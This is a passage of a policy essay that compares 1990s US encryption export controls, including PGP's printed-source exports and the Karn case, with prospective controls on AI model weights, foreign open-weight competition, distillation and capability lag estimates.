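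Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, explain that an attacker could again change the browser's request. The server signed its reply, but the signature did not cover which option it had chosen, so the browser took the weak numbers for a normal response. Of the 539,000 secure sites the researchers found among the million most popular domains, 8.4%, or roughly 45,000, were vulnerable, and 92% of these used one of two primes. Most of the work of breaking the exchange depends only on the prime *p*, so after a week of calculation for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

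The controls were partly to blame, since the weak options existed only because export law had required them. But careless programming caused the FREAK bug, and server operators had left obsolete options on for 15 years. Green concludes that deliberate weaknesses in encryption are never worth having. The two attacks support the narrower claim that a weakness designed for foreigners can eventually expose Americans too, including the agency that wanted it.

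### Why the government gave way

The day after the government reversed its policy in September 1999, McCullagh (1999), in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, asked why Attorney General Janet Reno now accepted overseas sales of strong encryption when she had warned Congress against them as recently as July. Several pressures had built up. Commercial pressure best explains which products the government released from control and in what order, while the courts probably mattered more for source code.

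The administration relaxed the rules industry by industry. In May 1997 it let banks give customers abroad home-banking software with keys of any length. In July 1998 it eased exports to financial institutions in 45 countries, including the world's 100 largest banks. Health companies and online merchants followed that autumn. These businesses needed to send sensitive data over the internet, and Brokat had already shown that foreign firms would supply the banks if American firms could not. The White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) lists electronic commerce first among the interests the policy served.

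Foreign competition is harder to separate from the growth of online commerce, and officials changed their account of it. In 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration still said that neither the controls nor commercial rivals seriously threatened American dominance. A year later it acknowledged the continued development of foreign products and described the new policy as a response to the international market.

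The United States had also tried to make its competitors follow similar rules. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 33 countries then coordinated their controls on arms and dual-use goods, but members could export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. In December 1998, after two years of negotiation, they closed what the Bureau called a loophole by setting a 64-bit limit for such products. They also stopped controlling any encryption of 56 bits or less.

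On paper, this was a considerable success for American diplomacy, which makes the retreat nine months later look odder. But each government still wrote and enforced its own rules, and some producers were in countries outside the arrangement. Israel, home of the successful security company Check Point, was not a member, and neither was Estonia, where Cybernetica told customers it could sell strong encryption to almost any country.

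Industry had meanwhile gained support in Congress. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, a bill to loosen the controls, had 257 co-sponsors in the 435-member House of Representatives. New America credits this support to a sustained campaign by companies, privacy advocates and technical experts from across the political spectrum. In July 1999 the bill reached the committee that schedules votes. The administration announced its new policy less than eight weeks later, and the timing suggests that it wanted to act before Congress did.

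Still, the bill was not close to becoming law. Five committees had produced conflicting versions, two of which would have given the president more power to restrict exports. The bill had 33 fewer co-sponsors than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto if every member voted. A Senate bill would have raised the limit to 64 bits immediately and allowed 128-bit products by 2002. The administration loosened the controls further and sooner than the Senate bill would have, so fear of Congress cannot fully explain its decision.

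Harris (2014), in *On 40-bit encryption*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, calls the *Bernstein* lawsuit the main reason for the change. The timing fits, since an appeals court had ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, but the content of the new policy fits less well. *Bernstein* concerned source code, yet an early draft of the new rules did not exempt freely available source code. The Commerce Department added that exemption before January 2000, after companies and privacy groups had complained. The ruling may well have made officials more willing to add it, but it gave them little reason to allow the export of compiled retail products with keys of any length.

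Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, report that industry saw the new rules as a victory. The security writer Ian Grigg disagreed in his 2008 post on Financial Cryptography, calling the retreat a "tactical withdrawal" from a position the government could no longer hold. The cypherpunks, a loose movement of programmers who had fought the controls, lost their common enemy and drifted apart. Customers stopped paying attention to security, and in Grigg's view the government kept discouraging good encryption by other means.

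Some of the record supports him. The government kept some of its review, reporting and licensing requirements, and in September 1999 it asked Congress for $80 million over four years for an FBI centre that would help investigators deal with encryption. The NSA also seems to have been involved in the new policy. At the White House (1999) briefing announcing it, the deputy national security adviser thanked the agency's deputy director for her part in the work.

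Grigg offers no evidence, however, that officials planned to keep the internet insecure, and one of his own readers gave a simpler explanation for the cypherpunks' decline, which was that ordinary people found their tools too hard to use. Adrian and colleagues do show that the NSA could do well without export limits. They found that documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 were consistent with the agency having broken the 1,024-bit Diffie-Hellman exchanges that protected many private corporate networks. Those exchanges were full-strength encryption by 1990s standards, and no export rule had weakened them.

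## Whether weights could leave a country as the PGP books did

The source code of PGP, the email encryption program, left the United States in printed books because the export rules covered code on a disk but not the same code on paper. Printing the weights of a leading AI model would be impractical, since they would fill at least tens of millions of pages. But the books were mainly a way to export the code legally. Copies of PGP had already spread abroad over the internet, and weights can spread the same way.

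### The 1991 release and the investigation

In 1991 the US Senate was considering an anti-crime bill with a non-binding clause stating that companies offering communications systems should give the government a way to read the messages they carried. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, feared that encryption without such access would soon be illegal. That June, while the clause was still pending, he released his encryption program PGP, short for Pretty Good Privacy. *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, his statement for the *Bernstein* lawsuit, explains that he gave the program away so that it would spread as widely as possible.

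Phil Zimmermann published PGP inside the United States, but people soon copied it to other countries. Programmers around the world added to it until little of his original code remained, and it became the usual program for encrypting email. Amnesty International used it, and others used it to protect witnesses to human-rights abuses in the Balkans, Burma, Guatemala and Tibet.

The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of breaking the arms export rules. In November 1994 customs officers detained him at Dulles airport, near Washington, on his way home from a speaking tour, and questioned him without his lawyer. The government closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so the case produced no ruling on whether someone who gives software away inside the United States is responsible for copies that turn up abroad.

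### The MIT Press book

In March 1994 the State Department decided that it had no authority over exports of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included printed source code for several strong ciphers. While the investigation was still running, Zimmermann decided to test the rules by printing all of PGP's source code as a book and asking the Department for the same decision. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to stop the export of a book that anyone could find in a library.

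The code was meant to be scanned. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns a picture of a page back into text, which a compiler could then turn into a working program. Zimmermann says that MIT Press, the publisher, told the Department in its request that the book contained all the code needed for PGP, in a typeface that scanners could read.

Robert Prior, an editor at MIT Press, states in *Declaration of Robert V. Prior* that he sent the page proofs to the State Department on 24 January 1995. A month later he learned that the review should take 20 to 30 days. He telephoned every week or two, and in April he wrote to ask for faster handling.

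On 6 June, still without an answer, the press published the book. It shipped copies to its British warehouse and to bookshops in Europe, Israel, Australia and Japan. The same day, a State Department official told Prior that the Commerce Department saw no reason to treat the book as military. The official added informally that the NSA wanted to control it, but would not put this in writing. Zimmermann's statement gives March as the publication date, but Prior's account follows the publisher's correspondence.

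The State Department never replied. The book sold out two printings, and no agency tried to stop it. MIT Press had exported the code without punishment, but it had no ruling that another publisher could rely on. Zimmermann also noted that government lawyers defending a related lawsuit had said the government was reconsidering its policy of allowing the export of such books.

By September 1995 a group at the University of Bremen in Germany was already turning the book back into software. Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, reported that students had scanned every page, producing about 150 megabytes of images, and had started on the character recognition. Hortmann, a mathematician there, expected editing scripts to fix most mistakes and the compiler to expose the rest. He planned to keep the images and all intermediate files as proof that the code came from the book rather than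 an illegal download. He was still trying to find out whether German law allowed him to publish the result.

### Phil Karn's disk

Phil Karn, a network engineer, filed the lawsuit that Zimmermann mentioned. A week after Karn obtained the favourable decision on *Applied Cryptography*, he asked the State Department about a floppy disk containing the source code printed in the back of the book. In May 1994 the Department decided that the disk was a munition. Karn appealed twice within the Department and lost both times.

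In the final refusal (U.S. Department of State, 1995), Assistant Secretary Thomas McNamara wrote that the Department controlled the disk because it could encrypt messages, regardless of any information it also contained. The code was text, but a user could compile it into a working program "with little effort". Karn implied in a reply on his website that foreigners could type in the code themselves.

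He sued in September 1995, and in March 1996 a federal judge, Charles Richey, rejected all of his claims. Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, dealt with three arguments:

- **The classification was arbitrary.** Richey held that he could not consider this, because the arms export law barred courts from reviewing what the government put on the munitions list.
- **The control violated free speech.** Richey assumed, without deciding, that source code was speech. But the government wanted to stop foreign targets from hiding their messages, and did not object to any idea in the code. He therefore applied the lenient test for rules that are neutral about content, which asks whether a rule serves an important interest and restricts speech no more than it needs to. He found that the control passed. Karn pointed out that the ciphers were already available abroad, but Richey treated this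 as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy, which judges should not second-guess.
- **The government had no good reason to treat a disk and a book differently.** Here the government needed only a rational basis. Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort than using the disk, and for Richey that was enough.

Karn appealed. While his appeal was pending, President Clinton moved encryption export controls to the Commerce Department under a different law, which did not expressly bar courts from reviewing such decisions. In January 1997 the appeals court sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider his claim that the decision was arbitrary, without ruling on free speech. The government's next brief, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, records that Karn then submitted the disk to the Commerce Department, which in August 1997 also classified it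 as controlled encryption software.

The case was still open when the rules of January 2000 freed publicly available source code, which gave Karn the right to export his disk. He let the court dismiss the case as moot, meaning that nothing remained to decide. The only judge to rule on his constitutional claims had rejected them, although popular accounts sometimes say that he won. In *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), Karn admits that the policy change was less satisfying than winning in court but says that he got everything he wanted "for all practical purposes".

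### The 1996 rule on printed code

Until the end of 1996, the freedom to export printed code depended on how officials had treated a few individual books. The Bureau of Export Administration then wrote that freedom into the regulations, but reserved the right to control "scannable" printed code later.

This reservation could have eliminated most of the exemption, because OCR software can read almost any clearly printed page and the Bureau did not say how legible code had to be to count as scannable. The reservation also reflected a weakness in the government's position. If officials controlled software because of what it could do, they should have treated a book that readers could turn into software within days almost the same as a disk.

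In *Scanning the Source Code*, a chapter of its 1998 book about the machine that broke DES, EFF argues that the government left paper alone because officials expected to lose in court if they censored books. Judges might not understand floppy disks or the internet, EFF reasoned, but they would recognise a ban on printing as censorship. EFF was sponsoring Bernstein's case against the government, so this is an opponent's guess at official motives, but it fits the way the State Department avoided giving MIT Press a written refusal.

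EFF also used the exemption, printing the machine's designs and software for readers to scan. It could not legally post the same pages online. But the Commerce Department had said that linking to encryption software on a foreign website was not an export, so EFF promised to link to any electronic copy that appeared abroad.

### Twelve volumes of PGP 5.0

By 1997 Zimmermann had founded a company, PGP, Inc., which wanted to sell its software worldwide. Gene Hoffman, who ran business development there, recalls in *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020) how the company and its lawyers decided to print the source code of PGP 5.0. The staff took copies to bookshops near San Francisco, expecting one of the shops to send them abroad, since the government was unlikely to prosecute a bookseller. When this took too long, Hoffman packed a set for FedEx and gave it to Lucky Green, a cypherpunk, who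 shipped it.

The Commerce Department called the company within days. PGP's lawyer, Bob Kohn, met the investigators and left unsure of the outcome. He told the programmers to keep copies of their work elsewhere in case the FBI raided the office. Two weeks later an official told him that selling a book was legal and that the inquiry was over.

Hoffman credits the books with ending the export controls and says encryption came off the munitions list a few months after they were published. But Clinton had ordered that transfer the previous November, about seven months before the books came out, and the controls on most compiled products lasted until 2000.

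Foreigners could get PGP 5.0 before the books provided a copy. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered the program free from a website that tried to block foreign visitors, but according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, it had already appeared on a server in the Netherlands. Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian who ran the international PGP website, organised the scanning because he wanted a version that people outside the United States could use legally.

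Besides using printed code, the project had to be independent to be legal, because the December 1996 rule generally prohibited Americans from giving technical help to people developing controlled encryption software abroad. Schumacher said that Zimmermann and PGP, Inc. had no part in his project. Hoffman's story of the FedEx box suggests that the company was more involved than that, although Schumacher may have meant only the scanning. The company had certainly designed the books to be scanned.

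The origin of each copy mattered for copyright too. PGP, Inc.'s *PGP International Freeware, Version 5.0 (Source Code Version)* (1997), the licence for the scanned code, allowed free non-commercial use but covered only code taken directly from the printed books. Two people could therefore have identical files, but only the one whose copy came directly from the books would be licensed. No court seems to have tested the arrangement. Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997) put a question mark after the word "Legally" in its report on the project.

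### How the volunteers rebuilt the program

Program code leaves little room for scanning errors. A reader can ignore a misspelling in a novel, but one wrong character may stop a program from compiling or, worse, change what it does without any warning. PGP, Inc. therefore printed a checksum on each line, a short code calculated from the characters in that line. EFF's chapter describes a later version of the format, which worked as follows:

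1. A scanner photographs the page, and OCR software turns the picture into text.
2. A checking program recalculates the checksum for each line and compares it with the printed one.
3. If they differ, for instance because the software has read a "1" as an "l", the program opens the line in a text editor for someone to correct.
4. A separate checksum for the whole page catches mistakes that the line checks miss.
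5. Once every page passes, the volunteers put the files back together and compile them.

The books also had to include the checking program, because a reader might have only the books to start from. The first part of the program fit on a single page, which the reader scanned and corrected by hand. The reader then ran this part on the scan of that same page. If it produced a clean copy of itself, the reader could use it to check a longer program, which checked everything else.

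The process went much less smoothly for PGP 5.0. In June 1997 Lucky Green (1997), in *Re: New PGP signatures*, passed on an appeal for proofreaders outside the United States. Each would get 100 pages and needed a computer but no scanner. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997), a report by one of the volunteers, lists what went wrong. The checksums counted spaces and tabs, but a tab on the printed page could hide several spaces, so proofreaders could not see the errors they had to correct. OCR software is designed for ordinary language, and it turned the programmers' abbreviation "cfb" into "cib" and misread some of the checksums. Comments, which computers ignore, took up perhaps 30% of the effort. Some of the pages went missing, so volunteers corrected their text without the original.

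In all, more than 70 people from across Europe spent over 1,000 hours on 12 volumes and more than 6,000 pages, according to Financial Cryptography. They finished the last 1% that August at Hacking in Progress, an outdoor festival in the Netherlands, where up to 20 people at a time worked in teams of two or three for about two days. They uploaded the finished code around 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

A few months later, two people did almost as much work in about 100 hours. Camphausen, who had helped to proofread PGP 5.0, asked in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (1998) how version 5.5 had appeared so quickly. Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University replied that he and Schumacher had corrected 5,000 pages between Christmas and 5 January. Their scanner fed itself 50 pages at a time and took just under 30 seconds a page. The new books had visible marks for tabs and repeated spaces,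 and came with much better repair software.

The time needed to make printed code usable had fallen from about ten minutes a page to little more than one. Judge Richey had accepted that books and disks could be treated differently partly because printed code took more effort to use, but within two years of his ruling much of that effort was no longer needed.

### Weights on paper

By the same calculation, a large AI model would fill far more pages. Developers often store each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte. At that size, a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 billion bytes, or 500 gigabytes. If a printed page holds about 3,000 bytes, the weights would fill 167 million pages, about 28,000 times as many as PGP 5.0.

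Real files can be somewhat larger. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, has about a trillion weights. Its files take up about 594 gigabytes because Moonshot AI stored some of the weights using more than 4 bits each.

| | Size | Pages at 3,000 bytes each | Compared with PGP 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP 5.0 source code | about 18 megabytes | 6,000 | 1 |
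| 1 billion weights at 4 bits | 500 megabytes | 167,000 | 28 times |
| 1 trillion weights at 4 bits | 500 gigabytes | 167 million | 28,000 times |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 594 gigabytes | 198 million | 33,000 times |

The figure of 3,000 bytes is reasonable for ordinary type, though smaller print can hold more. The web page *perfect ocr digital data* describes years of experiments in printing files and reading them back without error. Its author fitted 2.5 kilobytes on an A4 page using plain digits and letters, and 4.2 kilobytes after adding a checksum to each line, a method taken from the PGP project. In 2026, the author reached 16.7 kilobytes by using a small neural network to read 5-point type. (OCR-B, the typeface in which PGP, Inc. printed its code according to Hoffman, was one of the two worst in these tests, although it was designed for OCR.) Even at that density, a trillion weights would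 need about 30 million pages, or 5,000 times as many as PGP 5.0.

167 million pages printed on both sides of ordinary office paper would weigh about 400 tonnes. Nijssen's scanner, running day and night, would take roughly 150 years to read them. A machine that scanned 100 pages a minute would take about three years, and a government with a few dozen of these machines could finish in weeks. Exporting the weights on paper is possible in principle, but it would cost far more than sending the files by any other route.

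Weights would also be harder to proofread than most of PGP. A volunteer who saw "cib" in a program could guess that it should be "cfb", but weights are only numbers, and nobody can spot a wrong digit by looking. The PGP books contained one similar file, a compressed archive of binary data, which Nijssen called the "true horror" of PGP 5.0. For version 5.5, he rescanned every page with an error. This reduced the number of faulty or missing pages from 217 to 30 and then to six, which he corrected by hand. The whole file took less than eight hours. The same method would work for weights, but the pile of paper would be hundreds of thousands of times larger.

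A small model with a billion weights would fill 167,000 pages in ordinary type, which Nijssen's scanner could read in about eight weeks. At the highest density from the 2026 tests, it would need about 30,000 pages, only five times as many as PGP 5.0. A determined group of volunteers could manage that many. But models of this size run on a phone and are much less capable than the ones governments have tried to control.

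### Why weights do not need paper

The page counts show only how practical it would be to export a large model through the gap that the 1990s rules left for printed books. Weights are easier to move in digital form. A one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many homes have, can carry 500 gigabytes in a little over an hour, and a portable drive with that capacity fits in a pocket.

PGP's supporters exported its code on paper because they could not lawfully send it any other way. Today, the developer of an open-weight model in the United States can post the files online for anyone to download, because the export rules generally do not cover software that its developer has published. EFF would have preferred to post its own book online too.

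Paper would matter again only if the government restricted the online release of weights but exempted print, as it did with encryption. Even then, the exemption would be of almost no use to developers of large models, so the government could keep it and still prevent their lawful export. Exporting PGP on paper in 1997 took its supporters 1,000 hours of volunteer labour, but exporting a trillion weights that way would take hundreds of tonnes of paper and years of machine time.

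Unlawful copies would be much harder to control. Someone put PGP 5.0 on a Dutch server before Schumacher's volunteers had finished scanning, and one such leak is enough, because everyone else can copy from it. A large model's size gives its developer some protection that PGP never had, because security staff are more likely to notice 500 gigabytes leaving a company's network than 18 megabytes. But a patient thief can send the files in small pieces, and an employee with the right access may be able to carry them out on a drive.

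The code that runs a model still fits easily in a book. In 2023 the programmer Andrej Karpathy published *llama2.c*, a program of about 700 lines that runs small versions of Meta's Llama 2 models. It would fill about a dozen printed pages, and a typist could copy it in a day. Export controls on such code would be as easy to evade as the controls on PGP were, though a foreign reader would still need the weights to do anything useful with it.

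## Whether foreign developers can supply comparable weights

Foreign developers can supply open weights that roughly match the best closed American models of a few months earlier, but not the newest ones. In December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Chinese. Foreign supply is more concentrated than it was for encryption, which had hundreds of suppliers in dozens of countries by 1999. The strongest foreign AI models come from a handful of Chinese companies, which have relied partly on American chips and on the outputs of American models.

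### Chips, data and money

To sell encryption in the 1990s, a foreign company needed a published cipher, a few programmers and ordinary computers, whereas training a leading AI model requires thousands of specialised chips, trillions of words of text and experienced engineers.

The research group Epoch AI estimates how much arithmetic went into many models, counting each addition or multiplication as one operation. The table gives its estimates for three models, along with their scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The last column gives a rough cost for the same arithmetic on rented chips in late 2026, assuming that an Nvidia B300 chip performs 10^15 operations a second and rents for $7.19 an hour. That is the November price in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

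| Model | Released | Operations in training | Index score | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | $12 million |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | $130 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI, US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | $1 billion |

Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as GPT-5 less than six months later, with roughly a tenth of the computation. 2,000 rented B300s could do that much computation in about a month. Epoch AI calls its computation figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the three models' scores are too close to rank them. But the differences in computation are large enough that matching a leading model seems to take much less computation than developing one.

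The rental figures cover one successful training run and leave out experiments, failed attempts, data and salaries. A developer also needs chips to serve its customers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Gretzinger's argument that few organisations can produce an advanced model holds best for the newest models. Many governments and large companies could afford to spend $12 million, or several times that, to train a model like Kimi K2.5. They would have more trouble finding the engineers, and in China's case the chips.

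### The Chinese open-weight models

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and posted its weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2 Thinking. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). Anyone may download, alter and run them under a modified version of a permissive software licence. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company also published a technical report and some of its training software.

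Kimi K3 surprised people who had assumed China was six to twelve months behind. In tests by the evaluator Arena, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at programming website interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It also ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's leading model until that June, in Arena's broader comparison of written answers.

Moonshot AI ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after announcing Kimi K3, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let companies with more chips run the model instead. But foreign encryption in the 1990s ran on an ordinary computer, while a foreign user of Kimi K3 needs either an expensive set of chips or a company that will rent out access.

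Moonshot AI has several Chinese rivals. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and then GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek makes the much cheaper V4-Pro. Alibaba publishes the weights of some of its Qwen models. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were producing leading open-weight models.

These models are also more useful than their predecessors. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed investors in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

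### Measuring the lag

The 1999 survey of foreign encryption counted products. Counting models would be of little use because a weak model can't substitute for a strong one. Researchers instead measure how many months the best open models trail the best closed ones.

The simplest way to measure how far an open model lags is to count the days between the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well and the release of the open model's weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this using scores on an index of many tests. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI posted its weights on 4 November. A month later, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open models, but its lag had grown to 93 days only because time had passed.

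Epoch AI averages over time instead. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Since the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average lag was four months. This test is generous, because an open model that is probably somewhat worse can still pass. When the researchers required a higher score from the open model, the lag rose to six months.

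Both methods probably understate the lag. Closed developers do not always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 sets of tests and puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

The lag also varies by task, which matters if a government worries mainly about one dangerous use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking problems and on attacks against simulated company networks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short problems as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On one network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months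 older. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its tests to get the most out of them.

Kimi K3's results show that a general ranking can be misleading. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

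The table lists the main estimates. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a GPT model from the previous December. The CAISI figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and the latest hacking estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Measured by | Models and tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
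| Epoch AI | Best open models, general, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, general, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Digital Watch, from CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, general, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general, November 2026 | 64 days |
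| AISI | Open models, hacking, January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly between 2025 and early 2026, while AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk. The sharpest narrowing since then comes from two models by one company, on a single index.

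Measuring the gap in months can also hide a change in its size. When Kimi K3 appeared, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. The blogger thezvi was less impressed and guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind. Thezvi thought this was fewer months than before, but wrote that "the months are denser now" because closed models were improving faster.

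### Distillation

Developers who are behind catch up partly by using the models that are ahead. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of a more capable one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions and saves the answers. It can discard wrong answers automatically, for example by running the programs the teacher has written. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers word by word, as in ordinary training.

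The teacher model's answers are valuable because they contain worked reasoning. A mathematics problem on the web may come with only its final answer, but a good teacher model will write out each step. The student model's developer would otherwise have to pay experts to write such examples or use much more computing power on trial and error.

A foreign developer with an account at the company that runs a model can train its own model on the outputs, without access to the weights. Foreign competitors could therefore gain some of a model's abilities even if a government protected the weights perfectly. Encryption in the 1990s had no real equivalent. The Swiss researchers who designed the IDEA cipher did not need to learn from an American product, so American companies could not have slowed them by closing accounts.

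Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). It found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own models on the outputs of American ones, partly to make up for restrictions on chips. This practice, known as distillation, is not illegal, and developers elsewhere use it too. But in July 2026 Anthropic blamed unauthorised distillation for the speed at which Chinese rivals were closing the gap, and called for tighter export controls (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in that explanation because it competes with these companies.

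It is much harder to say how much of Chinese progress comes from distillation. *America First*, an essay on Kimi K3, accepts that Moonshot AI borrowed something from American models but argues that this cannot explain all of the model's abilities. Chinese developers have also invented techniques that American companies now use in their models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor hacking results. That would make sense if the American models refused most requests for working attacks, because Kimi K3 would then have had few such answers to learn from.

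Events in late 2026 offer a partial test. OpenAI and Anthropic had made distillation harder, and on 19 November a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres outside China. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing capacity abroad.

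If these accounts are right, Chinese developers depend on American models and chips, and losing either would slow them. But they can still make progress without American technology. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model based on an existing one, and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

### Controls on American open releases

Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, was the best American open-weight model that month. By Raschka's measure, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months ahead. If the government had forbidden Amazon to publish Ergo, people abroad could still have downloaded a better general model from China. A control on models at this level would do little except send users to Chinese suppliers. The argument from foreign availability is stronger here than it was for mass-market software in the 1990s, when American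 companies made most of what people wanted.

The same argument does not cover every future release. The best closed American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Anthropic posted its weights, foreigners would gain abilities that no substitute offered. They could also distill the model more effectively, because they could see the probability of every possible next word and run as many queries as their hardware allowed. Customers of an online service usually see only the output text, and the company can close their accounts. Blocking such a release could delay foreign developers by months, possibly longer in areas such as hacking where open models are weaker.

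Foreign supply also depends on companies that may stop releasing their weights. Alibaba has kept some of its stronger models, including Qwen3-Max, on its own servers, according to Epoch AI's records. If other Chinese developers did the same, or their government told them to, American open models would have fewer substitutes.

The lag also weakens Cody's argument that rival models made the June 2026 order against Anthropic futile, though it may have been futile for other reasons. The best foreign open-weight model that month, GLM-5.2, was about as good overall as an American model from the previous December. Foreign users who lost access to Anthropic's newest models could probably have found something similar only from another American company, which the US government could also have restricted.

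### An agreement among governments

The Wassenaar Arrangement left out some producers of encryption, and even a much larger agreement would have had trouble limiting its spread, since any country with a few good programmers could become a supplier.

Far fewer countries can supply leading models. According to Epoch AI, every model to lead its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover the developers of nearly all the strongest models, without having to include each company separately. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones, but the Chinese companies are all subject to the same government.

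An agreement with only two essential parties is simpler to design, but not necessarily easier to reach. The United States struggled to persuade even friendly governments to support key recovery. China is a rival, and it benefits from the present arrangement because its companies win users around the world by giving away models that American companies would charge for.

The number of possible suppliers also grows as a given level of ability takes less computing to reach. If a model like GPT-5 could be matched with a tenth of the computing within six months, developers in a third country might reach the same level a year or two later. An agreement would have to set its limits well above what such countries could produce, or include them as they caught up. It could not control weights that people had already downloaded.

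Whether the United States needs China's agreement depends partly on distillation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, data and staff from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and the answers of American models. If most of the progress comes from their own resources, the Chinese companies would catch up within months and then move ahead. If much of it depends on the United States, they would slow down too, which *America First* considers very plausible. The evidence so far supports some dependence but does not show how much.

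### What a few months are worth

A lag by foreign developers mattered much less for encryption than it does for AI models, because a good cipher does not become obsolete when someone invents another. IDEA still protected messages well years after its publication, so a foreign buyer lost little by using it. A model that was the best six months ago is worse than the current best, so even a determined foreign user has to wait for the newest abilities.

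Once an open model has a particular ability, people who need only that ability can keep using it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Closed models are better at other things, but that makes no difference to an attacker with this aim.

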